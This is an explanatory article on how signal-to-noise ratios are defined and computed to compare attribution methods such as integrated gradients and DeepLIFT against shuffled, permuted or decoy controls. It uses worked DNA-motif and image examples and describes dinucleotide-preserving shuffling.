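# Signal-to-noise measures for comparing attribution methods against shuffled baselines

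## What do attribution methods produce, and why compare them with shuffled data?

An attribution method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and scores each feature of that input (a pixel, a word, a letter of DNA) for its contribution to the model's output. Biologists use the scores to find the stretches of DNA that led to a prediction. Engineers use them to check whether an image classifier depends on the object in the picture or on something else in it. There are many such methods, and they often give different scores for the same input and model, so people need a way to rank them.

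One way to make this comparison is with a signal-to-noise ratio. The numerator is the importance a method gives to the parts of the input that carry the evidence, and the denominator is the importance it gives to material without that evidence, which researchers often make by shuffling. There is no standard version of the ratio, and researchers working on images and genomics have defined several under different names.

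### Two attribution maps

Take a DNA sequence of 16 letters, TTAACACGTGGATTCA. Positions 5 to 10 hold CACGTG, a pattern to which the protein MAX binds. Biologists call a short recurring pattern of this kind a motif. Suppose that someone wrote the other ten letters at random, planted the motif among them, and trained a neural network to tell sequences with the motif from sequences without it. For this sequence the network outputs a number near 1, and an attribution method then returns 16 scores. The ones below are invented, but a clean result would look like this:

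| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter | T | T | A | A | C | A | C | G | T | G | G | A | T | T | C | A |
| Score | .02 | −.01 | .03 | .02 | .31 | .28 | .35 | .33 | .27 | .30 | .04 | −.02 | .01 | .03 | −.02 | .01 |

The row of scores is an attribution map, which is the full output of one method for one input and one model. Positions 5 to 10 are the informative region, the features that carry the evidence for the label. In this example, we know which features these are because somebody put them there.

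For an image, the map has a score for every pixel, and people usually draw it as a heatmap. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) built a data set with a planted object by laying a translucent watermark over a fixed spot near the top of 80% of 4,800 dog photographs and 20% of 4,800 cat photographs. The pixels under the watermark are therefore an informative region, but the animal is evidence too. Photographs generally contain many other clues, whereas in synthetic DNA the planted motif can be nearly the only one.

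### The methods that recur

Let $f(x)$ stand for the model's output on input $x$, and $A_i$ for the score of feature $i$.

The most direct approach is to change the input and record how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image and measured the change in the classifier's output, a method called occlusion. In silico mutagenesis is the equivalent for DNA. It replaces each letter with each of the other three and reruns the model each time. The 16-letter sequence needs 48 extra runs, and a sequence of 2,048 letters needs 6,144.

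Gradient methods are much cheaper, because one backward pass through the network covers every feature at once. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. Gradient saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced for images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), takes the size of the gradient as the score:

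$$A_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, $A_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. For DNA, the network receives four numbers per position, a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three, so the multiplication keeps only the gradient for the letter present. SmoothGrad averages the saliency map over several copies of the input with random noise added. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, used 25 copies of each sequence, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1.

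*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a way that all of these methods can fail. Its example amounts to a network with output $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ and both inputs equal to 1. In DNA terms, the sequence contains two copies of a motif, and one is enough for the full output. Destroying either copy alone doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero, so in silico mutagenesis and gradient saliency both give the two copies a score of zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

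The remaining methods get round this by comparing the input with a reference input $x'$, some neutral starting point such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which moves in a straight line from the reference to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

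With two motif copies and a reference of zero, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so each copy scores 0.5. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass. At each nonlinear unit, it replaces the gradient with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from their values on the reference. It also gives 0.5 to each copy, and its scores sum to the difference in output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

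Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT each use one reference input. Expected gradients generalises integrated gradients to a distribution of references, and DeepSHAP does the same for DeepLIFT (*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, 2023).

### Why ranking the methods is hard

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for a prediction. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a map has as many unknowns as the input has features, while the model supplies only one prediction. Completeness is a single equation, so infinitely many maps satisfy it.

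The choice among attribution methods can be a matter of taste. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the features on, attributes half to each. Both maps are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either is "somewhat subjective".

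Tests on real models have a different problem, which is that the result may not reflect the quality of the attribution method. One test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the output falls, but the output may fall only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. Another measures the share of attribution inside a box drawn round the object, but this penalises a method for highlighting the background even when the network uses it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. They reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead.

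Looking at an attribution map doesn't settle whether a network used the highlighted feature. Clark and colleagues trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. The first group's training pictures had a watermark more often in one class than the other, the second group's had it on half of the cats and half of the dogs, and the third group's had no watermark. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images for all three groups. The first group did use the watermark, since their AUROC (the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test data where the watermark no longer went with the class. The third group had learned nothing about watermarks, but their maps looked much the same, as did the output of an edge-detection filter that doesn't involve a network. Someone who saw only the first group's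 maps would have correctly concluded that those networks used the watermark, but the maps were not good evidence for it.

### The idea of a control

Majdandzic and colleagues note that real measurements of where proteins bind DNA come with no ground truth for attribution, whereas synthetic sequences with a planted motif show exactly which letters matter. But even when we know those letters, we don't know how large their scores should be. An average of 0.31 over the motif means little on its own, because the methods don't share a unit. A gradient is measured in output per unit of input, while an integrated gradients score is in units of output, and multiplying every score in a map by ten leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

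Dividing a score by a second score from the same method removes the unit. The natural divisor is the importance the method assigns to a control, which is input with nothing to find. Rearranging the example sequence gives GATCTACATAGTCAGT, which has the same five As, five Ts, three Cs and three Gs but no CACGTG. If a method assigns these letters as much importance as it assigned the motif, its high score on the motif is not evidence that it located anything. A useful method should score the informative region well above the control.

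Evaluations without such a check can mislead. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) applied two existing quality measures to real attribution methods and to a random selection of pixels. For most of the image classifiers it tested, neither measure could clearly distinguish the random selection from the real attributions. Han and Kim (2026), in the preprint *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, describe a similar problem in genomics. Papers in that field report how much the highest-scoring window overlaps a known motif, but a raw overlap of 0.06 can't be interpreted without knowing the overlap for an uninformative map, which isn't zero.

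A shuffled sequence works as a control only if shuffling removes the features the model relies on. Shuffling preserves the overall frequency of letters, so a network that has learned to use letter frequency can still do so on a shuffled sequence. Large attribution scores there may then accurately reflect a model that ignores the motif.

### What "baseline" means

In most papers on attribution methods, "baseline" means the reference input. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), for example, defines it as an uninformative input, such as a black image, to which the model assigns a near-zero score. The method uses this baseline to compute the attribution map, so changing the baseline changes the map. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that a feature with a large score under one reference can be irrelevant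 under another. In papers that evaluate methods, "baseline" often means the control, which is used only to judge the map for the real input, not to produce it.

References and controls are easy to confuse in genomics, because researchers there also make reference inputs by shuffling. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* used 20 shuffled versions of each sequence as references for DeepLIFT/SHAP, and *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* used 100 shuffled regulatory sequences as the background for DeepSHAP. Neither set is a control in the sense above. If the same shuffled sequence were used as both reference and control, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in integrated gradients would be zero, so every score in the control would be zero and the ratio would have no finite value.

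"Baseline" has other meanings too. Han and Kim use it for the score of an uninformative map, and Clark and colleagues use it for both the pictures without watermarks and the edge filter. "Reference input" and "control" are less ambiguous terms.

### What "signal-to-noise" means

"Noise" also has several meanings. It can mean noise in the data, such as measurement error in a laboratory assay or wrong labels on photographs, which exists before anyone computes an attribution. It can mean variation across repeated runs, because training the same network twice from different random starting weights will produce different maps for the same sequence. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* measures this variation separately, as "ensemble consistency". Or it can mean the importance that a method gives to the control, which is the sense used in the region-to-control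 ratio. Low noise in this last sense doesn't rule out variation across runs. For example, two training runs might each give the motif ten times the importance of the control and still rank the letters within the motif differently.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses "noise" in another sense, to mean the part of a single map that has no spatial structure, the speckle in a heatmap. Measuring it requires neither an informative region nor a control.

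The region-to-control sense also has no single agreed formula. In *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations* (2021), an influential study of motifs and attribution on synthetic DNA, Koo and Ploenzke score attribution maps by AUROC and a related area under the precision-recall curve, rather than defining a signal-to-noise ratio. AUROC here is the probability that a random motif position outscores a random background position. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a motif at 0.02 over a background of 0.01 does as well as a motif at 0.30 over the same background.

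A later paper from Koo's laboratory, *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, 2022), does define a signal-to-noise measure. The signal is the mean attribution at the planted motif positions, and the noise is the mean of the ten highest false-positive scores. The paper uses the worst false positives because biologists look for motifs at the peaks, and an average over the whole background would hide a few high false peaks. This version uses no shuffling, and it was designed to compare 327 accurate networks rather than attribution methods.

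Clark and colleagues divide the mean importance in the watermarked area by the mean over the entire image, including the watermark. Other papers report the share of attribution inside an object's outline. The simplest measure is the mean absolute attribution per feature in the informative region, divided by the same mean in the control. Even this measure varies, because the control may be a shuffled copy or the rest of the same input. With the other ten letters as the control, the 16-letter map above has a ratio of 14.6. Dividing by the mean over all 16 letters, as Clark and colleagues do with pixels, gives 2.4, and the share of attribution inside the motif is 90%.

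## How is the ratio calculated?

The ratio is the average attribution score in the informative region divided by the average score in the control. Computing these averages first requires choosing how to reduce the attribution map to one score per position and how to treat negative scores. These choices can easily double the ratio.

### One score per position

A network's input has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue) or four per letter of DNA, and most attribution methods return a score for each number. Researchers then have to combine these into one score per pixel or letter. If a pixel's three channels score 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the sum is 0, the mean absolute value is 0.2 and the largest value is 0.3, so whether the pixel appears irrelevant or fairly important depends on how the scores are combined.

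*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes a benchmark of 10,000 rendered scenes, with questions about the objects in them. It reports no consensus on how to pool the channels, so it compares ten ways, four of which first set negative channel values to zero. For each attribution method, it reports the score from whichever pooling scored highest. This is generous to the methods, because someone with an ordinary photograph and no ground truth can't tell which pooling is best. Clark and colleagues instead take the absolute value in each channel and average the three for every method.

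For DNA, Majdandzic and colleagues keep only the score of the nucleotide present at each position. For gradient methods, they recommend first subtracting the mean of the four gradients at a position from each of them. The four inputs at a position always sum to 1, so no training sequence raises all four together, and the network's response to such a change is arbitrary. Subtracting the mean removes that part of the gradient.

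Subtracting the mean gradient across the four bases at each position can change the ratio a lot. Suppose a motif position and a background position both hold an A. The gradients for A, C, G and T are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 at the motif position, and 0.25, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.15 at the background position. The raw scores are the gradients for A, 0.6 and 0.25, which give a ratio of 2.4. Subtracting the means of 0.3 and 0.2 gives corrected scores of 0.3 and 0.05, a ratio of 6.

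### Negative scores

A negative score means the feature pushed the output down. For the 16-letter map in the previous section, the ratio is 14.6 if we use absolute values, 19.2 if we set negative scores to zero, and 27.9 if we average the signed scores. The motif scores are all positive, so the differences come only from the background.

Signed averages are the riskiest option. If the background scores are noise around zero, their signed mean shrinks as the control gets longer, and the ratio grows without any improvement in the map. The mean can also be negative. Keeping only positive scores avoids a negative mean, but with symmetric noise it halves the denominator relative to averaging absolute values, which doubles the ratio. It also discards real evidence, because a motif that lowers the output, such as a repressor's binding site, would score zero.

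The sign of a score also doesn't reliably separate the region from the control. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explained how language models choose between a singular and a plural verb, and treated the verb's subject as the informative region. One of their measures counts a token as correct if it has a positive score inside the subject, or a zero or negative score outside it. Random scores get 0.5 on this measure, and most of the attribution methods scored lower. They concluded that the assumption behind the measure was wrong.

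Absolute values are the safest default for these reasons, although the choice doesn't affect every method. Gradient saliency already takes absolute values, and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer, sets negative values to zero as its final step. Neither method's final scores are negative, so all three options give the same ratio. Switching from absolute to positive scores can therefore change the ratio only for other methods.

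### Three versions of the ratio

Let a fraction $f$ of the input's features lie in the informative region, and let the rest of the same input be the control. Write $r$ for the mean absolute attribution in the region and $c$ for the mean in the control. The region-to-control ratio is

$$R = \frac{r}{c}$$

The second version is the region's share of the total importance. The region holds $fr$ per feature of the input and the control holds $(1-f)c$, so

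$$m = \frac{fr}{fr + (1-f)c} = \frac{fR}{fR + 1 - f}$$

where the last step divides the top and bottom by $c$. The third version is enrichment, the region's mean divided by the mean over the whole input:

$$e = \frac{r}{fr + (1-f)c} = \frac{R}{fR + 1 - f} = \frac{m}{f}$$

$R$ has no upper limit. $m$ can't exceed 1, so $e$ can't exceed $1/f$. With $R = 4$, the other two versions depend heavily on the size of the region:

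| Region's fraction $f$ | Share $m$ | Enrichment $e$ | Highest possible $e$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.88 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 3.08 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2 |

A share of 0.80 on a data set with large objects and 0.31 on one with small objects can describe equally good maps. For a single input, $f$ is fixed, so the share, the enrichment and $R$ all rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between methods differ. At $f = 0.5$, methods with $R$ of 10 and 100 have enrichments of 1.82 and 1.98, which look almost tied.

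Correcting for chance doesn't remove the dependence on size. Han and Kim correct an overlap score $s$ for its chance level $\pi$ by computing $(s-\pi)/(1-\pi)$, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. If we correct $m$ the same way, with $f$ as its chance level, $R = 4$ corresponds to a corrected score of 0.23 for the region filling a tenth of the input and 0.60 for the one filling half.

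A published $m$ for a single input converts back to $R$ if the paper also gives $f$:

$$R = \frac{m(1-f)}{f(1-m)}$$

An average of $m$ or $e$ over many inputs converts only roughly to $R$, because the formula isn't linear. In the watermark study, for example, the watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels and its enrichment is typically about 2, which corresponds to an $R$ of about 2.3.

These conversions work only when the control is the rest of the same input. With a shuffled copy as the control, $R$ no longer determines $m$. Suppose the motif in the 16-letter sequence averages 0.307 and a shuffled copy averages 0.021. $R$ is then 14.6, regardless of the scores of the other ten letters in the real sequence. The motif's share would be 90% if those letters also averaged 0.021, but 48% if they averaged 0.2.

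Image researchers often prefer $m$ and $e$ because both can still be calculated when the box around an object fills the whole image. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, used them to compare variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output back through the network and splits it at each unit in proportion to what each of the unit's inputs contributed. Earlier work had divided the relevance inside the rectangular box supplied with the data by the relevance outside it, which is impossible when nothing lies outside. The 2019 paper counted only positive relevance, so $m$ is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box, and $e$ is that share multiplied by the image's area over the box's area.

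Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that the size-weighted version puts extra emphasis on small boxes. Because its limit is $1/f$, a box that covers 1% of the picture can contribute up to 100 to an average, while a box that covers half of it can contribute at most 2. A few small objects can therefore dominate the result.

Using a box instead of an exact outline also lowers $R$. If the object's pixels score 4, all other pixels score 1, and the object fills 60% of its box, the mean score inside the box is 2.8, so $R$ is 2.8 instead of 4. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark avoids this problem because its renderer supplies a mask of each object's pixels.

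When a method gives the control exactly zero, $R$ is infinite, while $m$ is 1 and $e$ is $1/f$. Adding a small constant to the denominator makes $R$ finite, but its value then depends on an arbitrary choice of constant. With a region mean of 0.3, a constant of 0.01 gives 30 and a constant of 0.001 gives 300.

### What transformations do to R

Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves $R$ unchanged. Other transformations change it, even when they leave every position in the same order.

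The table gives $R$ for two invented maps. In the even map, every feature in the region scores 4 and every control feature scores 1. In the spiky map, every feature in the region scores 2, while nine control features score 0 and one scores 10. The table also gives AUROC for the spiky map, with ties counting half. The even map has an AUROC of 1 in every row.

| Transformation | $R$, even map | $R$, spiky map | AUROC, spiky map |
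| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Multiply by 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Square | 16 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Add 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Cap at 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.95 |

Squaring takes the even map from 4 to 16. A rival method with region scores of 5 and control scores of 1 would beat it before the squaring and lose to it afterwards, although no position in either map changed rank. On the spiky map, squaring has the opposite effect, because the one large control score grows the most. In general, squaring turns $R$ into

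$$R^2 \cdot \frac{1+v_r^2}{1+v_c^2}$$

where $v_r$ and $v_c$ are the standard deviations of the absolute scores in the region and the control, each divided by its mean. The 16-letter map goes from 14.6 to 179, somewhat below the 213 that $R^2$ alone would give, because its background is more uneven than its motif.

Published evaluations do use squaring. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tests squared versions of the gradient, gradient times input and SmoothGrad, and keeps whichever version does best. In language models, where each token is a long vector, Arras and colleagues sum either the absolute values or the squares of the gradient, and also report the better result. A squared gradient and a plain gradient order single features identically, so a large difference in $R$ between them is a poor guide to which one located the evidence.

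Capping is common because a few extreme pixels can make the rest of a heatmap invisible. Capping lowers $R$ when the extreme scores are in the region and raises $R$ when they are in the control, so it can hide a false peak that would mislead a biologist looking for motifs.

Dividing a map by a constant does not change the ratio if the region and control come from the same map. If they come from different maps, dividing each by a different constant distorts the ratio. Suppose that the ten background scores in the 16-letter example came from a shuffled copy. The highest score is 0.35 in the real sequence and 0.04 in the copy. If we divide each map by its own maximum, the motif averages 0.88 and the control 0.53, and the ratio falls from 14.6 to 1.7. This normalisation removes the difference in size that the ratio is meant to measure, so both maps need to be divided by the same constant or left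 unnormalised.

Rescaling a map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 also subtracts a constant, so the ratio depends on whether rescaling comes before or after taking absolute values. For the 16-letter map, rescaling the signed scores gives a ratio of 10.5, while taking absolute values first gives 27.0.

Rescaling attribution maps doesn't make their regional averages comparable across methods. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, normalise each map to between 0 and 1 and average it over a region, but they warn that two methods may still operate on different scales, so they compare each method with itself, on pairs of models or pairs of inputs.

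Several of these steps often occur together. In *Respect the Model*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2024) divide each map by its maximum, enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels and limit the scores to between −1 and 1 before computing their measures. After the division, the limit affects only negative scores larger in magnitude than the maximum. The enlargement probably matters more, because some of their maps start as a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels, and an object smaller than that shares its score with the background around it, which lowers $R$ only because of the coarse resolution.

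### Rank and localisation measures

AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve use only the order of the scores, so no strictly increasing transformation changes them. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as we go down the list of positions from the highest score. Precision is the fraction of the positions so far that lie in the region, and recall is the fraction of the region found so far. Majdandzic and colleagues compute both areas for synthetic DNA. They count a position as part of a motif only if the motif constrains the letter there by more than 0.1 bits, out of a possible 2, and they use positions with no constraint as the background.

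Rank measures still depend on some of the earlier choices. Taking absolute values can change the ranking when some scores are negative, since it moves −0.5 from below 0.1 to above it. Pooling the channels differently can also reorder the positions. A cap creates ties, which is why the last row of the table has a different AUROC.

$R$, which compares averages, can disagree sharply with AUROC, which compares ranks. Suppose a region has ten features, one scoring 100 and nine scoring 0, and every control feature scores 1. $R$ is 10, but AUROC is 0.1 because nine of the ten region features score below every control feature. Whether the map is good depends on which features the model uses. If it uses only the one that scores 100, the map is right and AUROC is misleading.

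*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* proposes one measure of each type. Relevance mass accuracy is $m$. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the object. For every attribution method, the same variant scored best on both measures, and the ranking of the methods was largely the same.

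The share of relevance a method puts on the right word and the rank it gives that word don't always favor the same method. On the small version of the language model GPT-2, Arras and colleagues found that LRP put a larger share of its positive relevance on the verb's subject than ALTI-Logit did (0.367 against 0.342). But ALTI-Logit, which divides the output among the tokens by tracing it through the attention layers, ranked the subject higher, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.808 against 0.706 for LRP. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the subject's highest-ranked token.

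The method with the higher $R$ may not rank the subject first. For example, in a ten-token sentence with a one-token subject, one method might give the subject 0.40 of the total attribution, another token 0.45, and the remaining eight 0.15 between them. A second method might give the subject 0.30 and divide the rest evenly among the other nine tokens. $R$ is 6 for the first method and 3.9 for the second, but only the second ranks the subject first. Someone who looks only at the top token should therefore prefer the second method, though someone who reads the whole heatmap might prefer the first.

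The pointing game is a rank measure that uses only the highest-scoring pixel. It reports the fraction of images in which that pixel lies on the object. Increasing transformations of the scores don't affect the result. Because the other pixels don't count, the spiky map fails even though its $R$ is 2, and a map with an $R$ barely above 1 can pass. On photographs, always pointing at the centre does well, because photographers tend to put the object there.

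Han and colleagues report the pointing game alongside attribution localisation, a form of $m$ that uses the object's outline. Localisation measures that first apply a threshold to the map divide the overlap between the pixels above the threshold and the object's outline by their combined area, so a map scores well only if it covers the whole object. A map that highlights only a dog's face would therefore score poorly, even though a network may recognise the dog from its face alone. $R$, $m$ and $e$ don't penalise such a map, because for a given total they ignore how the importance is spread within the region.

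## What should be shuffled, and what would an uninformative method score?

The meaning of a high ratio depends on the control. A ratio of 10 against a shuffled copy of the sequence suggests that the order of the letters matters, whereas a ratio of 10 against the rest of the same sequence shows only that the method scores one stretch higher than the others, perhaps just because that stretch lies in the middle.

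### Controls and their null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the dull explanation that a comparison could rule out. For a signal-to-noise ratio, it is always some version of "there is nothing special about this region", but the details depend on the control:

| Control | What it keeps | Null hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rest of the same input | The input and its map | The region gets no more importance per feature than its surroundings |
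| The same scores in random order | The set of scores | The scores have nothing to do with position |
| The region's outline, moved elsewhere | The map and the region's shape | The high parts of the map don't line up with the region |
| Shuffled input content | The composition of the input | The same letters or pixels get as much importance without the informative order |
| Decoy features | The rest of the input | Features the model uses get no more importance than features it ignores |

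Shuffled content and decoys require running the model and the attribution method again. The other controls need only the original map. (Randomising the network's weights or training labels is a different sort of control, because it changes the model.)

The rest of the input is the easiest control to obtain, but it may also contain evidence. In the watermarked photographs, for example, the control includes the dog.

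Permuting the scores is also easy, but it turns every map into speckle, while real maps are often smooth. Suppose an uninformative method always highlights six adjacent letters, placed at random in the 16-letter sequence. The block fits in 11 places, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of landing exactly on the six-letter motif. Permuted scores could highlight any of the 8,008 possible sets of six letters, so they would match the motif only once in 8,008 tries, and a lucky hit by the method would look like overwhelming evidence. Moving the region's outline instead keeps the block intact and gives the correct 1 in 11.

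*Monte Carlo Null Models for Genomic Data* (2014) describes a similar problem in a test of whether transcription factors, the proteins that bind DNA to regulate genes, bind inside genes more than expected. The test gave significant results when the null model scattered the binding sites uniformly, but none at a false discovery rate of 10% when the null model kept the distances between neighbouring sites.

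A shuffled control can be coarse or fine. *DART-Eval* (Patel, Singhal and colleagues, 2024) tested DNA language models with both. It compared the likelihoods that the models assigned to real and control sequences, not attribution maps, but the same controls would work for a signal-to-noise ratio. The coarse control shuffles a whole 350-letter regulatory element. The fine version compares a motif in the centre of a neutral background with a shuffled motif in the same background. The models nearly always did worse on the fine version. Patel and colleagues suggest that this is because a regulatory element has several binding sites, so a model that has learned only some motifs can still tell the element from its shuffled copy. Similarly, a high ratio against a fully shuffled element shows that something about the order of the letters matters, but not necessarily the motif in question.

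Decoys are features added to the input because the model ignores them. Geneticists use decoy genotypes for the same purpose. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant material to prompts for writing and summarising code, and made sure the model's output stayed the same. Their attribution method, FeatureSHAP, gave the additions negligible scores and did better than random scores and scores from a language model.

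But an unchanged output doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores the decoy. In the earlier example with two copies of a motif, adding the second copy doesn't change the output, yet integrated gradients reasonably credits both. A stricter check would also add the decoy to inputs that lack other features.

### How to shuffle DNA

In real DNA, some pairs of adjacent letters are consistently more common than others, and a network can learn these pair frequencies without learning any motif. A plain shuffle keeps the letter counts but destroys both the pair frequencies and the motif. Importance may therefore fall in the shuffled copy for either reason, and both effects count as motif signal in the ratio.

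*A comparison of RNA folding measures* describes a case where the type of shuffle changed the conclusion. Seffens and Digby examined 51 messenger RNAs and found that they had lower folding energy, and so folded more stably, than plainly shuffled versions. Workman and Krogh then examined 46 of the same 51, using shuffles that also preserved the counts of adjacent nucleotide pairs, and the difference disappeared. RNA stability depends heavily on how adjacent base pairs stack, so the plain shuffle had altered a factor that directly affects folding. The stricter shuffle doesn't remove every difference, since transfer RNAs in the later study still folded more stably than their shuffled versions.

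The dinucleotide-preserving shuffle keeps the count of every adjacent pair. It treats the sequence as a path through a graph, with a point for each distinct letter and an arrow for each adjacent pair. Jiang, Anderson and colleagues (2008), in *uShuffle*, give the example of AATAT, whose pairs are AA, AT, TA and AT. Its graph has one arrow from A to itself, two from A to T, and one from T to A. Reading the sequence from left to right follows every arrow once. Any other path that has the same start and end and uses every arrow once spells a sequence with the same pairs and letter counts. For AATAT, the only other such sequence is ATAAT, whereas a plain shuffle could produce any of 10 arrangements.

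Following arrows at random doesn't always work, because the path can get stuck. From A, the moves to T, back to A and to T again leave the path at T with no way out and the arrow from A to itself unused. The algorithm prevents this by deciding in advance which arrow the path will use when it leaves each letter for the last time:

1. For each letter except the one that ends the sequence, choose a last exit at random, such that following last exits from any letter eventually leads to the ending letter.
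2. List each letter's other outgoing arrows in random order, and put its last exit at the end of the list.
3. Start at the first letter of the sequence and keep taking the next unused arrow on the current letter's list until no arrows remain.

For AATAT, the last arrow from A has to go to T. The other two can come in either order, so the algorithm returns AATAT or ATAAT with equal probability.

To choose the last exits, Jiang and colleagues use Wilson's algorithm. It starts a random walk at each letter in turn, erases any loops, and stops when the walk reaches a letter already connected to the ending letter. Each valid set of last exits belongs to the same number of paths, so choosing uniformly among the sets makes every shuffled sequence equally likely. An earlier algorithm by Fitch also used paths through a graph, but it produced some sequences more often than others. Another approach draws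 new sequences from a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each letter depends on the letters before it. These sequences match the original pair counts only on average.

For the example sequence TTAACACGTGGATTCA, one dinucleotide-preserving shuffle is TGGACGTTCAATTACA. It keeps the pairs CG, TG and GG, which are missing from the first section's plain shuffle, GATCTACATAGTCAGT. The motif CACGTG is gone, but its middle four letters, ACGT, remain. A network may respond to such remnants, so it's worth searching shuffled copies for them.

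### One map, four ratios

Suppose that we run the model and the attribution method on TGGACGTTCAATTACA. The surviving ACGT gets scores of 0.14, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.12, and the other 12 letters average 0.0225 in absolute value. These numbers are invented, like the original map. The motif in the original sequence averages 0.307, and its ratio depends on the control:

| Control | Mean importance in the control | Ratio |
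| --- | --- | --- |
| The other ten letters of the sequence | 0.021 | 14.6 |
| The dinucleotide-preserving shuffle | 0.055 | 5.6 |
| The original scores, permuted (expected value) | 0.128 | 2.4 |
| The six-letter outline, moved to each of the ten other places where it fits | 0.160 | 1.9 |

Using the shuffled copy as the control gives a lower ratio than using the other ten letters, because part of the motif survived the shuffle. Permuting the scores spreads the motif's high scores over all 16 positions, so the control's expected mean is the mean of the whole map, and the ratio equals the enrichment from the previous section.

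The moved outline gives the lowest ratio because it overlaps the motif in nine of its ten positions. The only position clear of the motif is at the end of the sequence, and using it alone gives a ratio of 14.2. A long sequence still has plenty of positions left after the overlapping ones are excluded. Moving the outline also covers the middle of the sequence more often than the ends, unless the outline wraps around from the last letter to the first.

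A ratio of 14.6 from one paper and 5.6 from another could therefore describe the same map. Readers can compare ratios across papers only if each paper specifies its control.

### The chance level of the ratio

If the scores are unrelated to position, every ordering is equally likely. Each feature's expected score is then the mean of the whole map, so the region and the control have equal expected means. The chance level is $f$ for the region's share $m$, 1 for the enrichment $e$, and 0.5 for AUROC.

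The chance level of $R$ depends on when we divide. Take a map with scores of 1, 1 and 4 in random order, and a region of one feature. The three equally likely cases are:

| Score in the region | Mean in the control | $R$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

The region and the control both average 2, so the ratio of their averages is 1, but the average of the three ratios is 1.6. A study that calculates $R$ for each image and then averages could therefore report 1.6 for an uninformative method. Averaging the numerators and denominators separately before dividing avoids this, but gives more weight to inputs with large scores. The share $m$ doesn't have this problem because the total in its denominator is the same for every order.

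All of this assumes that somebody chose the region before looking at the scores. Biologists searching for unknown motifs instead choose the window with the highest total score. Consider scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 in random order. Across orders, a fixed region of two letters averages 2, the same as the other two letters. The best window of two letters always contains the 5, so it averages 3 while the remaining letters average 1, giving a ratio of 3 even though the order is random.

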